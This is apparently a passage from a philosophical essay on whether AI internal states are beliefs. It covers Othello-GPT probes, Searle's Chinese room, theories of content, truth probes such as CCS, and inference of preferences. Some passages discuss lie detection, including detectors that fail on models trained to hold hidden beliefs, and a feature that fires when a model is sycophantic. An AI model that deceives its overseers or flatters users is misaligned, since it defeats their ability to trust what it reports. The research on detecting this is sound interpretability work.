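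The low error counts for Othello-GPT don't by themselves rule out a dormant pathway, but Nanda and colleagues found some evidence against one for empty squares. They traced how first-layer attention transmits information about which squares the players have used, and found that what it adds to the activations points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction (the average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 is exactly opposite). So the network itself changes its activations along this direction in ordinary play. Showing that later layers respond to this change would take a further test.

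An edit can also leave the output unchanged when the network does use the information. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour at the fifth layer, but a probe on the next layer showed the original colour again. Later layers still had access to information from earlier moves that the edit hadn't changed, so they repeated the edit at each later layer. An inspector who didn't read those layers might have seen unchanged moves and concluded that the network didn't use its representation of the board. Likewise, if a network has two routes to the same answer, blocking one may not change the answer.

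An edit to one square may accidentally alter others, so it makes sense to reread all 64 squares afterwards. Even a successful edit that leaves the other squares unchanged doesn't show that only one description fits, for the reasons discussed under causal abstraction.

### Whether the network has one consistent board

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network keeps track of a board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random will pick a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, though it has no information about the board.

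Vafa and colleagues proposed two better tests. If two openings lead to the same board, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should correctly identify which continuations are legal after one but not the other. On the first test, Li and colleagues' network trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. The test is strict, because a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure for that pair of openings. But the championship network also did badly when Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of moves with random legal ones, completing only 5 per cent of games without an illegal move, compared with 97 per cent for the other network.

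This was hard to predict from the probe results, since probes could read more than 90 per cent of the squares from the championship network. Vafa and colleagues found the same mismatch in networks trained on the routes of Manhattan taxi rides. A linear probe could read the current intersection from one of these networks 91 per cent of the time, and nearly all the network's turns were legal. But maps reconstructed from such networks' routes had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers made the network take its lowest-ranked legal turn 10 per cent of the time, it completed only 6 per cent of trips.

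The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the difference between the two Othello networks by saying that a model recovers the structure of the world only as far as its training data require. Random games reach many positions that expert players avoid, so a network trained on random games can't rely only on patterns in expert play.

But even a network trained on millions of games may not be able to use information about the board for other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving Othello networks new tasks. They assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random, trained a network further on a few examples, and looked at its guesses for the rest. A network that bases its guesses on the board should give the same answer for any two games that reach the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards.

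| Transformer | Treats the same board alike | Tells different boards apart |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello first | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello first | 0.703 | 0.624 |

A perfect score is 1. Training on Othello made the transformer no better at treating the same board alike and worse at telling different boards apart. Further tests suggested that this was because the networks tended to lump together boards with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to write out the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They also cite work in which the internal computations of an Othello network looked like a "bag of heuristics", a collection of separate rules of thumb.

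This result is compatible with the editing experiments, which showed that Othello-GPT uses the board for the one task it already had. Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks and tested how easily a network learns to put the board to a new use. Someone who thinks, like Nilsson, that a stored fact is valuable for its unforeseen uses will still find the result disappointing.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) helps to explain why linear probes read some squares of the board more accurately than others. They read the squares that matter for the next move more accurately because training directly rewards the network for representing those squares. They still read the other squares better than chance, which the paper attributes to the network preparing information for later moves and using the same circuits in different situations.

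### Four standards for something like a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling a representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They are designed for a language model that internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to choose its output. Othello-GPT doesn't process sentences, but a claim about the board, such as "E3 is mine", can be true or false, so the standards can be adapted to it. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

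Accuracy requires that what the inspector reads be mostly true on subjects where the system ought to be right. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a system does well. Othello-GPT clearly meets this standard when trained on random games, with 99.6 per cent of squares read correctly. But accuracy alone can mislead, because something other than truth may match the right answers on the test data. Probes for truth in language models have failed this way when researchers added "not" to the sentences.

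Coherence requires that claims with the same meaning get the same verdict and that the verdicts fit together logically. In Othello, the closest equivalent to a paraphrase is a different order of moves that leads to the same board. Vafa and colleagues' score of 0.98 for the network trained on random games is some evidence of coherence, although it is based on the network's moves, not its activations. The network trained on championship games fails their test. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the representation to cover logical combinations, such as "E3 is mine and D3 is empty". An inspector can combine the results of two probes, but none of these experiments tested whether the network itself represents the combination.

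Uniformity requires one way of reading beliefs to work across different subjects. Othello-GPT deals with only one subject, so researchers can't fully test uniformity on it, but they can test whether the same reading works from one move to the next. Herrmann and Levinstein say that reversing a truth direction for some subjects would count as a different way of decoding. By that standard, reading the discs as black and white fails, since the same activation means black on one move and white on the next. Reading them as "mine" and "yours" passes, though each square still needs its own direction. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the uniformity standard is pragmatic. A system that tracked the truth in a piecemeal way might have beliefs in some sense, but an inspector would have no general method of finding them.

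The use criterion requires a system to rely on the representation in the way appropriate for a belief. Othello-GPT meets this criterion in choosing legal moves, subject to the doubts about endgames and dormant pathways. A person who believes that the disc on E3 is hers can also count her discs or worry about losing them. Othello-GPT uses its board representation only to choose moves, and the retraining experiments suggest that similar networks don't easily learn to use theirs for anything else.

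Testing whether a language model uses the information found in it will be much harder than testing Othello-GPT, which has a single task and, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), only 25.3 million weights. The rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should follow from an edited board. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that grammar is similarly easy, because changing "people" from plural to singular inside a model should make "is" a likelier next word than "are". But if an inspector edits a model so that it no longer represents umbrellas as keeping people dry, she can't tell what the edit should do until she knows what the model is aiming at. If it was trying to give good advice, it should stop recommending umbrellas in the rain, but if it was trying to get someone wet, it might start recommending them.

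## Telling what an internal state is about

Suppose an inspector finds an activation in the robot's network that rises whenever the robot faces an open door, and her interventions show that the robot relies on it when deciding whether to drive on. The activation might mean *the door is open*, *the doorway is bright* or *it is safe to drive on*, and her evidence fits all three equally well. Searle would say that nothing in the program could make it mean anything.

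### The Chinese room

In 1980 Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters, and the rules tell him which characters to write in reply, based only on the characters' shapes. The sheets contain stories and questions about them, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant ate his burnt hamburger. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions about stories, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a program determines how a system handles symbols but not what they mean.

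A belief has to be about something. So if Searle is right, an inspector could read a whole program and every state it goes through without being able to verify that the program believes anything.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system, like a computer's processor, and the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. But his head might then contain two systems. If someone asks him in English whether he likes hamburgers, he gives his own opinion, but if someone asks in Chinese, he follows the rules and may give the opposite answer without knowing it. So although he doesn't understand Chinese, something in his head might. However, the systems reply doesn't explain why a certain character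 means *hamburger* and not *soup*.

The robot reply is an attempt to explain this. If the program controlled a robot with cameras and arms, the character for *hamburger* would tend to appear when a hamburger was in front of the robot. Searle answered that he could sit inside the robot's head and follow the same rules. Some of the characters would now come from a camera, but he wouldn't know that, and they would still be meaningless shapes to him. He also pointed out that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes that handling symbols isn't enough, since they add causal links to the outside world.

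Searle was right about that concession, whatever one thinks about understanding. Suppose an engineer switches the bit program's input from the switch in the door frame to a lamp that sends a pulse whenever it goes on or off. The program and its states are the same, but its 1 now records that the lamp is on. As with McCarthy's thermostat, the program listing doesn't show where the input comes from, so an inspector has to follow the wire.

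### Identical machines, different thoughts

In 1975 Putnam used a thought experiment to make a similar point about people. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. It looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth were in the same internal state, ignoring the water in their bodies. But when Oscar said "water" he was talking about H₂O, and his double was talking about XYZ. Tyler Burge and other philosophers extended the argument from words to beliefs. The view that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings is called externalism.

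Software, unlike people, often has exact copies. A company might install the same network in two robots, one in Leeds and one in Lyon. If they face open doors that look the same, every number in their memories may be the same too. Yet one robot has information about a door in Leeds and the other about a door in Lyon. If the Leeds door closes while both cameras are pointed elsewhere, the first robot's information becomes false and the second's stays true, though nothing inside either machine has changed.

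Some philosophers reply that the two robots also share a kind of content, called narrow content, which explains why both drive forward. An inspector who only wants to predict what a robot will do next may need only narrow content. But she can't tell whether the robot is right until she knows which door its state is about.

People disagree in the same way about language models. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Mandelkern and Linzen use externalist arguments to claim that these models can refer to things in the world, while Piantadosi and Hill emphasise the roles concepts play inside the model. On an externalist account, a model's "Paris" might refer to Paris because people who had dealings with the city wrote the training text, and the weights alone wouldn't show that connection.

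### Where content might come from

Suppose the robot learned to drive by day, in a building where open doors let in sunlight. Its activation responds to brightness in the doorway. One night a caretaker shines a torch at a shut door, the activation rises, and the robot drives into the door. Either the activation wrongly represented the door as open, or it correctly represented a bright doorway and the robot's mistake was to drive forward. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of content that could decide between these interpretations.

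On a causal account, a state is about whatever causes it. The simplest version makes error impossible. Torches also raise the robot's activation, so the activation would mean *open door or torchlight* and be correct in both cases. Fodor proposed that wrong causes produce a state only because the right one does. A muddy horse may make someone think "cow", but only because cows do, whereas cows would still make them think "cow" if horses didn't. To apply this to the robot, the inspector has to ask what would happen if some of these causal connections were broken. If open doors were dark, they would no longer raise the activation, but torches still would. So on Fodor's account the activation seems to be about brightness.

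On informational accounts, what a state is about depends on how reliably it occurs with a fact. The philosopher Fred Dretske's standard was as strict as Rosenschein's, but it took background conditions into account. The activation carries the information that the door is open by day, when only an open door raises it, but not at night, when a torch can raise it too. An inspector therefore needs to know about the robot's surroundings as well as its circuit. To allow for mistakes, Dretske said that a state gets its content during a learning period and can misrepresent things afterwards. This makes the activation about the door, provided that nobody shone a torch at a shut door while the robot was learning. But it is hard to say exactly when learning ends.

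On teleological accounts, developed by Ruth Millikan and others, a state is about what it has the function of indicating. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but their function is to pump, because natural selection favoured them for pumping. Similarly, training strengthened the robot's activation because it helped the robot get through open doors. On this account, the activation means *the door is open*, and the robot made a mistake about the door. To establish this, the inspector needs to know what data the robot learned from and what its training rewarded.

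Even a complete history of a system may not settle what its internal states are about. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are nearly always flies. Its visual state could have the function of indicating flies, food, or small dark moving things, and philosophers still disagree about which. If a state's history determines what it is about, then a network that got the same weights as a trained network by accident rather than by training would have states that were about nothing. Some people find that absurd, since the two networks would behave identically.

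*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses training history to decide whether a model's states are beliefs at all. A state can carry information without being a belief, as tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife. Even a state that represents the world needn't be a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining oneself as head chef of a French restaurant. The paper argues that a model trained only to predict text has no states whose function is to be true, because a false representation of the world that predicted the text better would still fulfil its function. Further training that rewards truthful answers could give some of the model's states this function and so make them beliefs.

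Herrmann and Levinstein object to inferring how a system achieves its training goal from the goal itself. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, but humans still track the truth because doing so helps them reproduce. There is also reason to doubt that the further training changes much. Human raters can reward only what seems true to them, so a state that indicated what raters accept would earn the same rewards as one that indicated what is true.

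So an inspector who wants to know what a state is about has to look beyond the machine. How far depends on the system and on which account she accepts. For the bit program, she need only follow a wire to the door frame. For the robot, she may have to find out how the building was lit during training. For a language model, she needs to know about the training text and the rewards used in later training, which developers often keep private. This adds work, but it doesn't make the task impossible in the way Searle's argument might suggest, because she can examine more than the program.

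### A search for truth without labels

Researchers face this problem when they look for a "truth direction" in a language model, meaning a weighted sum of activations that is high for true statements and low for false ones. If they found one, they might be able to tell what the model takes to be true even when it writes something else. They usually train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. But people can't label statements whose truth they don't know, which are often the ones they most want to ask about.

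Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They turned each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. The probe turns the results into two probabilities, $p^+$ that the "Yes" text is true and $p^-$ that the "No" text is true. Exactly one of the texts is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

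$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe for being undecided, since otherwise it could give every text a probability of 0.5. For the two statements about cats, four possible probes would have these losses:

| $p^+$ (cats are mammals) | $p^-$ (cats aren't mammals) | First term | Second term | Loss |
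|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two probes do equally well, although one of them labels true statements false and false statements true. CCS can sort statements into two groups, but its loss doesn't show which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so the lowest possible score was 50 per cent.

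On ten sets of questions, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2 per cent over five models. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards particular answers, averaged 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the accuracy of CCS on that model was 82.1 per cent before and 83.8 per cent after. This suggested that CCS might be reading what the model knew rather than what it was about to write.

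### Negations, bananas and Alice

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both kinds of probe on simple negations in the language model LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on labelled sentences about other topics classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific facts correctly. They got only 37 to 41 per cent right on negated versions of the same facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Training them on the original facts and on negated sentences about companies raised this to between 53 and 60 per cent.

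The CCS probes had a very low loss but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. In the last layer, they gave an average probability of 0.968 to sentences without a negation and 0.035 to sentences with one, though only about half of each kind were true. They had mostly learned to detect the word "not". A probe that does this perfectly has a loss of zero, because exactly one statement in each pair contains a negation. Subtracting the averages was meant to prevent this but did not.

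Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is general. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let $h$ be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe for which $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Its loss is

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0 + 0$$

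A probe can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss by answering each question according to the number of letters in it. A second theorem shows that, with a slightly corrected loss, for any CCS probe and any other way of sorting the questions, there is a probe that sorts them that way and has exactly the same loss.

These theorems don't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS learns in practice. They prompted Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, to say whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of them detected the added word perfectly. CCS finds whatever is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out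 that the method implicitly assumes this will be knowledge once the "Yes" and "No" averages have been subtracted.

In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues warn against concluding that the probes had found a representation of Alice's belief. The probes might only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in Alice's opinion.

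### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have explained much of the trouble with negation. In 2024 Bürger and colleagues proposed that two directions in a model's activations depend on truth. One, $t_G$, works in the same way for all sentences. The other, $t_P$, reverses when a sentence contains a negation. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for a sentence without a negation and −1 for one with a negation. Then the activations are approximately

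$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average that doesn't depend on truth. Suppose $\mu$ is zero and the two directions affect separate activations. In an early layer, $t_G$ has strength 1 and $t_P$ has strength 2, and in a later layer it is the other way round. An inspector trains a probe at each layer using only the first two sentences, which gives weights of (1, 2) at the early layer and (2, 1) at the later one:

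| Statement | Early activations | Early score | Later activations | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | (−2, −1) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | (−2, 1) | −3 |

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that probes on early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model, misjudge negated sentences that probes on later layers get right. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on sentences without negations ranked nearly all the false negated sentences above the true ones. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth, and the general direction, which doesn't reverse, accounted for about 0.1. The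 two shares were equal at layer 12, and the general direction's was larger after that. An inspector who tried only one layer could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Whether a truth probe works on negated statements also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. Beating chance is a low standard, but *Social Priors* (2026) reports a stronger result in Qwen3-32B, where a direction found by Bürger's method perfectly separated true from false statements, both with and without negations.

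Bao and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, and these did little or no better than chance. So the probes weren't producing the truth direction by themselves. But this result doesn't show whether the direction is about truth or about what people commonly say, because an untrained model has no information about either.

Changing the topic causes more trouble than negation does. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers, and the probes were 97 per cent accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. *How High Is 0.6?* calculates that a classifier using only the wording would have scored 49 per cent, so the probes were clearly detecting more than wording here. But a probe trained only on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" sentences scored 7 per cent on a 13-billion-weight model and 55 per cent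 on a 70-billion-weight one. A classifier that relied on wording scored 0, because a pair of numbers that makes one kind of sentence true makes the other false. The smaller model's probe seems to have mainly learned which number came first.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one type often did badly on another, but a probe trained on all five did well. The paper concludes that models have both general and specialised truth directions. Altering the specialised directions affected the model more, which suggests that the model relies on them more than on the general direction, which an inspector would most like to use.

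Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions were mainly reliable for simple facts. When checking a statement required arithmetic or counting how many cities in a list are in Germany, the directions appeared in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to those statements.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that probes became less accurate when superficial changes made the statements less like their training examples, even if the model still answered the questions correctly. This problem may be worse in larger models. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney tested lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights. When a prompt told the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs.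 Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning still did well (0.82 accuracy), partly because Cooney had used that same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

### What else a "truth" probe might track

To rule out something that merely coincides with truth in the test data, the inspector has to find cases in which the two differ.

| What the probe may track | Test | Result to expect if it tracks truth |
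|---|---|---|
| The sentence has no "not" | Negate the sentences | High scores become low, and low scores become high |
| People commonly say it | Use popular myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory, and true sums that few people have ever written, such as 37 × 481 = 17,797 | The myths score low and the sums score high |
| It is likely text | Choose pairs in which the model gives the false sentence a higher probability than the true one | The true sentence still scores higher |
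| This speaker would say it | Attribute the same sentence to different speakers | The score stays the same |
| The model is about to give this answer | Put wrong answers in the prompt so that the model copies them | The score stays the same when the answer changes |

The arithmetic results are a reason to suspect that some probes track familiar facts. But a probe may also fail on a sum because the model hasn't computed the answer, so the inspector should use sums the model can do.

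*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of truth. Another probe, which separated falsehoods that people in a past era believed from those they would have rejected, used a direction nearly at right angles to the truth direction. This is some evidence that the truth probes don't track what people of that time believed, which the model seems to represent separately.

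The tests involving speakers and answers have gone less well. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed to a model a conversation in which an AI comes to describe itself as a god. The model's scores for general facts hardly changed, but its scores for questions related to the conversation reversed, so that false answers scored as factual. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers and then tracked the probe's score as the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score moved with whichever answer the model ended up keeping.

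These changes don't rule out belief, because someone who hears a good argument should change her mind. To make the tests fair, the inspector should add only text that gives no evidence about the question, such as "Banana". If the score still changes, the probe isn't tracking truth or a sensible belief. (Whether a model in a role-play is only pretending is a further question.)

An inspector looking for beliefs also doesn't want a state that always matches the truth, because beliefs can be false. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them. A probe trained on correct labels could likewise extract truths from a model that the model doesn't believe. To check for this, the inspector could train the model further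 on a false claim until it relies on that claim in its answers. A state that represents the model's beliefs should then mark the claim as true.

Some rival interpretations of an internal state are much harder to exclude. To tell whether the state tracks *true* or *accepted by scientists*, a researcher needs a statement that she knows is true, that scientists don't accept, and that the model has enough information to classify as true. Such statements are rare, and Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that anyone can exclude every rival interpretation and still label the statements correctly.

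She could then ask what function training gave the state, as a teleological account suggests. For a model trained only to predict text, a state that tracked what knowledgeable people write would be at least as useful as one that tracked the truth, because where the two differ, the model has to predict what people wrote. Later training that rewards correct answers could favour tracking the truth, but only on questions where whoever gives the rewards can tell when those people are wrong.

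## Telling belief from desire, pretence and report

Suppose the inspector has established that a state in the robot's network means *the door is open*. The robot might believe that the door is open, want it open, be supposing that it is open while comparing routes, or be about to repeat a sentence that someone asked it to say. To find out which, the inspector could let the robot see that the door is shut, and then give it a different job.

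| If the state is | When the robot sees that the door is shut | When someone gives the robot a new job |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | The state disappears | The robot still uses the state if the door matters to the new job |
| A desire | The state remains, and the robot pushes the door | The state may disappear, if the robot wanted the door open only for the old job |
| A supposition | The state remains until the robot has compared the routes | The robot drops the supposition |
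| Part of a recital | The state remains until the robot has said the sentence | The state still affects only what the robot says |

### Marks of belief

The table is based on features that philosophers often use to distinguish belief from other attitudes. One is that belief aims at truth, which Hofweber and colleagues use to distinguish it from imagining. This aim also distinguishes belief from desire, since wanting a shut door to be open is not a mistake.

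An easier mark to test is that beliefs respond to evidence. Evidence that a door is shut is a reason to stop believing that it is open, but not a reason to stop wanting it open. Desires can respond to evidence in other ways, since someone may stop wanting a job when she learns what it pays. Beliefs also shouldn't change for reasons unrelated to their truth, such as a friend wanting you to agree.

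Beliefs also guide action whatever the goal, so the guard robot and the delivery robot act differently on the same belief about the door. Chalmers describes a matching principle for desire, on which a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Belief and desire are each defined partly by the other, so a robot that stays put in front of an open door may believe that the door is shut, or may not want to go through. The inspector can tell these explanations apart by changing the robot's goal but not its evidence.

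None of these marks is decisive. People cling to some beliefs against the evidence, and someone reasoning from a supposition may use it to plan for several goals. A state that has all three marks is still a much better candidate for a belief than one that merely matches the facts.

### Whether a model's beliefs ought to be coherent

If a system's states aim at truth, they ought to be consistent, because contradictory beliefs can't both be true. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether this requirement applies to language models. They distinguish the irrational, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, from the arational, such as a toaster, to which standards of rationality don't apply.

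Like a toaster, a model trained only to predict text seems to be under no requirement to be coherent. Unlike the world people learn from, the text it learns from is full of contradictions, and contradicting itself may be the right way to imitate that text. Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence becomes a requirement once further training rewards truthful answers.

They also want the requirement to cover degrees of belief, or credences. A model assigns probabilities to words, not to propositions, so they define its credence in a proposition $p$ by asking "Is it the case that $p$?" They add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, $as(p)$, and all the ways of saying no, $ds(p)$, and ignore evasive answers:

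$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to answers that mean yes, 0.2 to answers that mean no and 0.2 to evasions, its credence is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that the door is open and 0.6 that it isn't. These should add up to 1. One can measure how far they are from the truth by counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, squaring each difference and adding the squares. A lower score is better. Subtracting 0.15 from both credences makes them coherent and improves the score whether the door is open or shut:

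| Credences (open, not open) | Score if the door is open | Score if the door is shut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate however the world turns out. So a person or model that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent.

This gives an inspector limited help. Contradictions in a model's answers may mean that the model is failing to be rational, or that it has faithfully learned contradictory text. The definition of credence also depends entirely on what the model would say. Hofweber and colleagues accept that it captures only "revealed belief" and doesn't work for a model that can lie. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther would firmly believe that the Earth is flat.

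They also doubt that norms for revising beliefs apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. That seems too strict, since they say that people get evidence from what others tell them as well as from perception, and a model that reads a report in its prompt seems to be doing something similar.

### Thought logging

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining an AI system in terms of its propositional attitudes rather than only the concepts active in it. As a long-term goal, he proposes thought logging, in which a second system uses the computational facts about an AI system to list its attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, then a judgement, with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A full log may be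 impossible, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*, so the logger would have to record only attitudes that are active or important.

Every entry in such a log has to include an attitude as well as a content. Chalmers reviewed the main methods in 2025 and found them much better at identifying contents than attitudes.

| Method | Content it can reveal | Attitude it can reveal |
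|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | One chosen fact at a time | Something like belief |
| Probes | One chosen proposition at a time, though some newer probes build propositions from parts | Something like belief |
| Sparse auto-encoders | A great many concepts, but few whole propositions | None clearly |
| Written reasoning | Whole sentences | Goals and probabilities too, if what the model writes is accurate |

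In causal tracing, researchers give a model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupt the activations for the tower's name, so that the model no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activations in different layers to see which ones bring the answer back. They can make the model answer "Rome" instead by altering a layer found this way. The altered model also advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the change affects more than one sentence. But it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower's name, which one would expect it to do if it believed the tower was there.

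A sparse auto-encoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The largest one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time. One unit responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Another is active when the model is being sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that a system can flatter people without the concept of flattery, let alone the goal of flattering anyone.

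A model's written reasoning is in sentences and may include explicit statements of its goals. But it is often an inaccurate account of why the model gave an answer, and it probably leaves out important attitudes.

Probes reveal something like belief because researchers train them on statements labelled true or false. To train a probe for desires in the same way, they would need examples of things they know the model wants.

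### An agent that always picks A

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that choices alone can't show what an agent wants. People sometimes choose against their own values, as when a smoker who wants to stop lights a cigarette. An observer therefore has to infer both a reward function $R$, which scores the options, and a planner $p$, which turns the scores into choices. The pair fits the agent if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation.

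Consider an agent that always picks A over B. At least three pairs fit it:

| Interpretation | Score for A | Score for B | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| It values A and does what it values | 1 | 0 | Pick the highest score |
| It disvalues A and does what it disvalues | −1 | 0 | Pick the lowest score |
| It values nothing | 0 | 0 | Pick A whatever the scores are |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that every reward function fits every policy if one chooses a suitable planner. More observation won't help, because they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy.

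When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Running any pair produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. All three pairs in the table are close to that minimum, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer one of them. The first rewrites the policy as scores, with an instruction to pick the highest. The second changes "highest" to "lowest" and reverses the signs of the scores, which takes only a few more characters. The third adds a blank reward function to the policy.

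The same trick works on a realistic account of a person's values and biases. Reversing both the values and the planner gives an account of about the same length, on which she wants the opposite of everything she seems to want. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the realistic account will be longer than accounts like those in the table, so preferring simplicity would count against it. (Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic account was one character long. But she would need to know which account was right before inventing it.)

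The choice between these accounts doesn't matter for predicting the agent. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, makes the same point about physics theories that predict the same observations. But the choice matters to anyone who wants to help the agent, because giving it more of A would be kind on one account and cruel on another.

The theorem is about behaviour, so an inspector who can read the agent's program can distinguish programs that make the same choice. Suppose three programs all choose A over B. The first stores a score of 1 for A and 0 for B, and picks the option with the higher score. The second stores −1 for A and 0 for B, and picks the option with the lower score. The third just prints "A". The inspector can see that the third stores no scores. If she changes B's score to 2 in the other two, the first switches to B and the second still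 picks A.

So she can tell the programs apart, but it is less clear that the first two want different things. Engineers often write programs that minimise a number they call a cost. A route planner that picks the route with the lowest cost is trying to find the best route. Similarly, the second program may value A and record its values as costs. The line that picks the lowest score doesn't rule this out.

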